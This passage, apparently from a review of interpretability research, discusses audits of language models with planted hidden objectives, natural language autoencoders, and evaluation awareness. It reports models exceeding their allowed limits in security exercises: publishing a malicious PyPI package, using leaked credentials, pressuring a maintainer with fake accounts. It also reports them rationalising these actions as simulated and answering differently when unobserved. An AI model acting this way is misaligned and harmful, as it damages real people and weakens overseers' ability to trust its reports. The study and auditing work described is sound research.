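The most favourable example for SAEs was a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two output-only tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. This was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

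The agent often failed to use helpful evidence, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In another case, an SAE feature pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems. The hidden behaviour was to write programs that just return the expected test answers, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so these scores depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

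The average can also hide a tool's contribution. Petri's transcripts lowered the agent's overall success rate, but with them the agent caught a model that agrees with users' mistakes 41 times out of 64, up from 17. Like Hubinger's game, AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Descriptions that a second model turns back into activations

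SAE features need somebody to work out what they mean. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces written descriptions instead. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. They run the original model on some text and record an activation h from one layer at one token.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few hundred words at most.
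3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. They compare ĥ with h. The reconstructor learns to make better estimates, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that lead to better estimates.

The training minimises the average squared distance between the two activations, and the score is the share of variation that the round trip preserves:

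score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without making sense to a person. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. This training alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. They also penalised later drift in the verbaliser's writing.

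Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests its method on the model with the hidden objective. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) was trained on general text, without the documents about the invented study, and given to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won if it showed the model knew that its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. The paper reports that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found that the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models.

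This is a real advance over an SAE that had to be exposed to the planted documents, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work on the same model had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the link to reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, so they helped by connecting those behaviours to a motive.

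### Invented details

Fluent descriptions raise the problem of plausibility again. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about systems that learn from examples what a good explanation sounds like, and an NLA learns this way in its early training. The prompt for the practice summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about", so the descriptions would sound like thoughts whether or not they were accurate. The later training does tie the text to the activation, unlike in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, because a description with no information about the activation would lead to a poor reconstruction.

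The reconstruction score is only loosely tied to whether the details in a description are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions claimed about the text the model had been reading and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

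The errors follow patterns that readers can use. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too inconsistent to show whether any single claim was true.

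Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect.

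The checks for invented details all compare descriptions with the text the model had read. There is no known right answer against which to check a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely thought that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming those themes by other methods. NLAs are a good source of hypotheses, including in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 (see the next section), but the readability of a description is not evidence that it is right.

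### Traces of the planting

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that training on a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in language models.

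Researchers studied 33 models that they or others had altered by training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the planted subject, but the difference still revealed it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke, the model produced something like a baking manual.

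An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its error by adding a slight bias towards cake, whatever the input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

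The method needs a copy of the model from before the planting, but other tools may benefit from such traces too. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper found 87% of the behaviours planted by training on documents, in models that had been trained to imitate evasive answers. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about one subject is likely to produce something similar when it continues raw text. This result may therefore be weak evidence that the tool can find flaws that come from ordinary training.

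Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando*, which contain a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. "Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour. These models had learned to answer with just yes or no. They scored 86% as well as the unaltered model on general chat and 47% as well on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.

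Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of single correct answers. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models that recovered more of their general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). These results are correlations, and the second collection is small, but they suggest that a tool can fail a benchmark because planting the rule damaged the model.

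### More realistic flaws

Wang and colleagues would require planted-flaw models to pass three checks. The model must show the behaviour when the trigger is present, keep its general abilities, and produce outputs and activations that look like those of the original. To get closer to this, they blend the weights of the two versions:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The flaw is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. At some value in between, the flaw may still work while most of the side effects have faded. They don't recommend routinely mixing in general conversations, a remedy like the one Minder and colleagues had suggested, because it was associated with worse chat and less natural reasoning in the collection of 19 models.

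They also chose flaws that a medical model could plausibly pick up from its data. One of their models is more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, and another recommends lower doses for Asian patients. They tested each model on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex or ethnicity. When an AI agent investigated these models, it again did better with those that had stayed closer to the original.

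Closeness to the original is still only a proxy for realism. A flaw that develops gradually during a long training process might change a model in many ways, and nobody knows what a naturally acquired hidden goal would look like inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues can't tell which way of planting flaws is most realistic, so they want tools to be shown to work on many. Their results support this, because the average success rate across tools ranged from 51% on the easiest type of model to 22% on the hardest.

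### Benchmarks that people and models have already seen

Researchers who repeatedly test their tools on the same flaws will start to fit the tools to those flaws. The four secret triggers in the 2024 competition guarded against this, but only until the organisers published them. In AuditBench, the researchers limited tool development to 12 models, which left the other 44 for a fairer test.

The model with the hidden objective is the most exposed, because at least three research teams have used it and their papers describe that objective in detail. AI auditors may have been trained on those papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original game. Such auditors will become harder to find, so automated audits will need a steady supply of new, unpublished flaws.

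One defence of planted flaws is that they set a minimum standard. A tool that can't find a planted flaw with a strong, simple link to its trigger seems unlikely to find a subtler one. Damage from the planting weakens this argument, and Casper and colleagues were themselves unsure how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool. Success on planted flaws is even weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had helped in auditing games failed on behaviour that nobody had planted.

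## Audits of real models, and how laboratories changed their goals

When a developer audits a model before release, no one has planted a flaw for investigators to find, so there is no known answer to compare their findings with. Investigators who think they have read something in the model's activations need other evidence to check whether they are right. Anthropic has published several such cases since 2025. Two leading interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have cited these cases among their reasons for changing what they work on.

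### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model. Some of these were honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, such as a series of emails meant to draw it into blackmail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and six DeepMind colleagues, uses the case as its leading example and reports that the measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%.

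The model's low rate of deception could be due to better training or to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the low rate.

Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with a new model, describes experiments that suppressed the awareness from inside. Tim Hua, a researcher working on a similar project, summarises the method, which had roughly three steps:

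1. Find directions in the activations that seem to represent a test. Some came from SAE features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", which had become more active during training. Others came from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called a scenario fictional or real.
2. Run the model through the tests again while steering its activations away from those directions.
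3. Compare how often the model mentions a test, and how often it misbehaves, with and without steering.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that, with steering, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The DeepMind team puts the rate of misbehaviour with steering at roughly 8%.

The label on a feature is only a guess about what it represents, so the fall in mentions of testing and the rise in misbehaviour are the main check on the researchers' reading. The fall in mentions is weak evidence by itself, because steering might have stopped the model from saying that it suspected a test without removing the suspicion. The rise in misbehaviour makes that less likely, since a model that still suspected a test would have had the same reason to behave well. But steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the ordinary Sonnet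 4.5 may misbehave more or less often than the steered model's 8% when it takes a situation to be real.

Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior". Transformer notes that even the steered model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement was probably real. The DeepMind team went further than this evidence supports when it concluded that the tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

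Researchers could already see a problem from the model's outputs, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Steering also let them estimate how it might behave without that suspicion. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here, and that taking the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts had worked. According to Hua's summary, SAE features also helped, so the older research programme did contribute something.

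### More tools for Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic experimented with a wider set of interpretability methods as practical tools. Besides SAE features, it used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output. It also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words.

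These tools need different checks. An attribution graph implies that suppressing a certain feature will change the output, and researchers can test this directly. An oracle or an NLA produces fluent text that may include invented claims, so researchers have to confirm what it says another way. The clearest check on an NLA's reading of Opus 4.6 is the couplet experiment from the previous section, in which steering from "rabbit" towards "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. That result supports a claim about a planned word. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested is harder to check, because no single word in the output would confirm it.

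### What Claude Mythos 5 knew about its targets

Anthropic's next cases concerned harm that models had already done. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve secret data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

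Some of the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that they believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and admitted that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

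The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that would help it get an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Either the model made a terrible mistake in believing that all this was simulated, or it knew better and its written reasoning was a false account of why it acted.

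Anthropic looked for signs of hidden doubt with NLAs and with the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a body of text. Both found some:

- In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.
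- The model explicitly referred to the simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not.
- Researchers also interrupted the transcript to question the model. Of 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) produced stable signs of rationalisation, such as the description "building a justification for continuing".

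These are weak signals. Anthropic points out that the last one may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the NLA may simply have described that text. The 19% is hard to interpret without a rate for comparison. An activation can also encode that a web page looks genuine without the model having concluded anything from it.

Experiments on the model's behaviour gave stronger evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such outputs as real only three times, at about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise outputs from real systems, but seldom did so while it was acting. Its answers also depended on who might read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary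 question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see.

The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and let it continue. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time, the same as before. But when they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route.

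This last result is evidence against the model having known the truth all along, because the statement would then have told it nothing new. The experiments are more consistent with the model avoiding an unwelcome conclusion than with it reaching that conclusion and lying about it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Momentum may also have contributed. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed it.

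Anthropic called its interpretability results inconclusive on their own. It said it most trusted the model's written reasoning and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Familiarity is a questionable basis for that trust, given that the written reasoning had misled the company in July.

### When the reading had a comparison, or wasn't needed

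The second incident involved an unreleased research model, and this time Anthropic compared NLA readings between two groups of answers. Anthropic asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

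If that comparison group was the remaining 15 answers, it shows very little, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a set of 15 would contain no such sign about 48% of the time by chance. The model's admissions are more persuasive, since it agreed at least partly in every answer when researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased.

Changing the text was enough to find out why Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had written openly that the site was real, and in replays from that point it interacted with the site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made little difference (67%), but a banner prohibiting access cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit note from the user cut it to zero. The model had assumed that it had permission and rarely questioned this.

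### A second team and a similar incident

In its own tests in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models had acted against real people. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Its researchers weren't yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

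Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated replications of the test and studied the model's actions and stated reasons. They found that it often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This incident is different from the one on PyPI, but the institute found the same pattern. Anthropic's conclusion about biased reasoning is therefore fairly secure, though the activations contributed little to it.

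Evaluation awareness, already a problem with Sonnet 4.5, came up again when Anthropic tested newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower rate. Steering against evaluation awareness is one way to investigate the question.

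### Why a successful case is weak evidence for a tool

An audit of a single model has no control group. To learn what steering added in the Sonnet 4.5 case, Anthropic would have needed a second team with the same time and model but no access to its activations. That team might have made the scenarios more convincing, or told the model that they were real. AuditBench made this kind of comparison on models with planted flaws, and the best tools in it used only the models' outputs. The September investigation at least ran several methods side by side, and the simpler ones produced most of the findings.

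Outsiders also don't know how many of a tool's readings were followed up without result. Suppose the readings are worthless, but each has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to match something the model did. A team that follows up 40 of them will, on average, find two apparent matches to publish. Anthropic reported ambiguous results in September, including the innocent explanation for its own NLA descriptions, so selective reporting is less of a concern in that case. But nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from the cases it chose to publish.

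The developer is judging its own tool and its own model, so it has an interest in showing that the tool works and that the model is safe. However, Anthropic itself overturned the July account, which was the more comfortable one for the company. It has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. The investigation puts the incidents under outside scrutiny, but a test of the interpretability tools would need cases with known answers.

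### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. One reason was that more capable models had made it possible to study behaviour such as evaluation awareness directly. Another was that the field's successes had come from useful but very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team also regretted its earlier focus on SAE scores.

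Under its new method, researchers start from a "North Star", the real goal a project is meant to serve, and then look for a proxy task to stand in for it. To test a proxy, they ask whether succeeding at it would make them believe they had come closer to the North Star. If not, they need a different proxy.

For example, suppose the goal is to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. How often the model mentions tests is easy to measure, but a method could lower that number by teaching the model not to voice its suspicions. A better proxy might use a model trained to behave well only in tests, and measure whether a method makes it behave during a test as it does elsewhere. Hua and his colleagues have trained models of roughly this kind. Success on them would be evidence that a method works, although the result would carry over to naturally occurring evaluation awareness only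 if it works in a similar way to the trained kind.

The team also prefers simple methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to begin with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design something more complex only if these fail. In the shutdown case from an earlier section, for example, Nanda's team found the cause just by reading the model's reasoning and rewriting its instructions. A circuit analysis would have taken far longer, and it isn't clear what it would have added.

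The team still accepts exploratory projects driven by curiosity, provided researchers choose a setting that is likely to be useful and don't get lost in tangents. It argues that more researchers who share its goals should work in the pragmatic way, but doesn't claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. The team says its approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability but something broader, and that the name doesn't matter.

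### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement a year later, on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

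The reasons he gives are mostly about new needs:

- **Monitoring.** Developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, because more of the thinking happens without words. Besides Anthropic's own finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Investigations.** Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Explaining such behaviour often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability.
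- **Training.** Alignment training often generalises poorly and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers need a better way to anticipate its effects.

The September report contains an example that partly supports the first reason. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's references to a simulation misled it into treating the rest as acceptable. When researchers removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Written reasoning can evidently mislead a monitor, but in this case the remedy was to remove that reasoning from the transcript. A monitor that reads activations would have to work better than this simpler method.

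Anthropic blames its past methods less in its announcement than DeepMind did in its own. DeepMind decided that it hadn't learned what it needed to know from its old measures, while Lindsey mainly argues that safety work now needs interpretability sooner. Anthropic also keeps a larger stated role for basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

### Whether uses should guide research

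In the discussion under DeepMind's announcement, one critic objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If the most important discoveries have no foreseeable use, a team that requires one from every project will reject the work that leads to them, and a time limit of ten years, let alone 18 months, makes this worse. On this view, better proxies don't help, because nobody can write a proxy for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

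The critic also feared that measurable tasks would gradually replace the attempt to understand. He thought this had already happened once, when AI researchers set aside the study of cognition for deep learning, where progress was easier to measure, and that it could happen again in interpretability. A theory that takes ten years to mature will do worse than a linear probe or a better prompt in every comparison until it is ready, and a field that chose its methods by those results would drop the theory long before then. The critic conceded that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the other safety work he had in mind.

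DeepMind researchers replied that many people don't think safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. They argued that most progress comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI without "solving" alignment. A major new theory might reduce it further, or the search for one might waste a lot of time. Much of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is and how long researchers have. Somebody who expects dangerous systems within a few years, and thinks partial measures will help, has good reason to prefer work that produces results soon. Another commenter noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the problem.

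The history of SAEs partly supports each side. Researchers developed them in pursuit of full understanding, and their features later helped in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a use nobody had planned for. But the work on SAEs also relied on reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies for understanding. The DeepMind team felt that, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early Anthropic paper on SAEs, it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide that understanding. The critic's warning about legible scores applies to this work at least as much as to a test on harmful requests.

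Lindsey thinks objective tasks serve better as final checks than as guides. A team would follow its scientific judgement while developing a method, then use the task to test whether the method does anything useful. This avoids overfitting the method to the task and gives unusual ideas time to develop. The drawback is late feedback, which the DeepMind team came to regret in its own work on SAEs.

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly when most people "pivot quietly", but thought it came years late. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda from 2021, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance. Some warnings had been available. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for validated proxies in 2017, and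 in 2023, before most of the work on SAEs, Casper had called for benchmarks based on practical tasks. But scepticism about the whole approach didn't identify which parts would fail. The comparison with linear probes did that for SAEs, and it took little enough effort that researchers could have run it at the start.

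## What counts and surveys show about how the field chose its criteria

Several teams have studied interpretability researchers because technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the field's choice of tests. The teams tallied the methods papers use to evaluate explanations, traced who cites the results, and asked researchers how they choose their methods.

### How papers evaluate new methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major computer science conferences for papers from 2014 to 2020 with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title. They found 312 that introduced a new explanation method, and read the main text of each to see how its authors had evaluated the method:

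- 33% offered only examples, such as a few saliency maps that looked sensible.
- 58% measured the quality of the explanations in some way.
- 22% ran a study with people.

Some papers belong to both of the last two groups. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in a real application, which is the highest of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

Nauta and colleagues' review found that between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers that relied only on examples fell and the share that measured something rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. They conclude that evaluation is maturing. An earlier review of 190 papers dating back to 1990 found that only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, although the two reviews drew on different conferences.

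More measurement doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements by the quality they assess, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Papers measured coherence more often than correctness. Seventy-three papers measured only one quality, often coherence, so some of the 58% measured only plausibility, as the overlap scores described earlier do.

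### Two very different figures for tests with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase about testing with people in the title or abstract. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

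This percentage is accurate only if the other 18,001 papers contained no tests with people, but the team didn't read those papers. The team searched for phrases such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user interview", but not for the word "study". The search would therefore have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study", probably the most common name for such a test. It would also have missed any test that the abstract didn't mention.

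The 0.7% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 papers, all from twelve conferences and all introducing a method. That is already more than half the number Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) looked specifically for evaluations with people and identified 97 core papers from five years.

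Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have included tests with people. But Nauta and colleagues' figure, 22%, is about thirty times higher than theirs. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the collections, because Suh and colleagues' larger one includes preprints and work from less selective venues. If 22% of the papers in it had included tests with people, there would be about 4,000 of them. The true number is probably between 128 and 4,000.

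The findings from the papers they did read are more reliable. Even among on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts used terms related to human testing, 46% hadn't tested their explanations with people. Some had only compared their results with labels supplied by people, and others claimed their method was explainable by design. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or which of two was better when one was obviously bad. Such tests measure plausibility and give little evidence of whether anyone could use the explanation.

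A newer count covers 617 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, at three large machine learning conferences. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, but that sample is too small to estimate the model's error rate precisely.

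| Count | Papers | How the team identified tests with people | Share with such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, from twelve conferences | People read the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, from a database | Search of titles and abstracts, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, from three conferences | A language model judged each paper's claims | 11% |

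The fall from 22% to 11% may reflect the choice of conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference in 2025, about 19% of the vision papers and 20% of the language papers claimed a user study. Nauta and colleagues had included both conferences, so there is no clear evidence of a decline or an increase.

Some papers may not need a user study, such as one about how a network adds numbers. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientific uses of explanations don't call for broad human testing, and Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods presented as helping people. The low counts are most damaging for papers that present such methods.

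### Checks on smaller sets of papers

In 2023, Casper did a quick check of every paper from the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and by his engineering standard, none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value. In one, the authors called their own explanations "obviously better" than the alternatives. Four papers are too few to show how common this is, but Casper selected them by title so that he couldn't pick the worst examples.

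He also complained that researchers usually invent their own evaluation for each paper, which lets them choose measures that favour their method. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* described incompatible metrics as a persistent problem.

Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), not to be confused with the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, examined whether mechanistic papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Wang and colleagues, for example, didn't state the assumption that their patches don't activate a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues later demonstrated that patches can do this.

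None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In eight, the authors at least partly treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as sufficient support for a causal claim. The two exceptions were about how these scores can mislead.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and only one person rated them, so the result doesn't show how widespread the habit is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a follow-up had such a section, but this adds little because the two raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The raters agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

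### Whether other researchers use the findings

Researchers also judge work by whether others build on it. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured this for natural language processing in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected 185,384 papers, consisting of every paper from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cite them or that they cite. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and sorted 556 influential papers by theme.

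Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. The team looked at 456 outside papers that a citation database had marked as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. These results contradict the complaint that nobody outside interpretability uses its findings.

But the most prominent work in the field depended less on interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Other researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, and less often for their methods.

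The figures depend on a broad definition of the subject. Mosbach and colleagues included any work that aims to deepen understanding of language systems, such as datasets that test models for stereotypes. A new method for reducing bias could count as influenced by interpretability because it used such a dataset, even if nobody had looked inside a model. However, the initial set of papers left out the machine learning conferences and online forums where much mechanistic work appeared.

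In the survey, 61% of respondents didn't work on interpretability, and 60% of these said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or that outsiders may see only its best papers.

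When the team asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. A tenth mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. Some respondents rejected usefulness as a standard, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." The sample leaned towards academia, with 41% PhD students and only one industry practitioner who didn't do research.

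Influence is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. Mosbach and colleagues note that influential papers often introduced new metaphors, such as components that read from and write to a "residual stream". A good metaphor can help researchers think of new methods, but a paper with a misleading one could get just as many citations.

### Two communities that studied the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that interpretability split into two communities partly by historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of neural language models since at least 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a dedicated track at a main conference from 2020.

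Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his team's work on circuits from saliency maps, which dominated research on image models and were losing credibility. The approach was new in that field, but when he and others turned to language models in 2021, they took up questions that the older community was already studying, often with similar methods.

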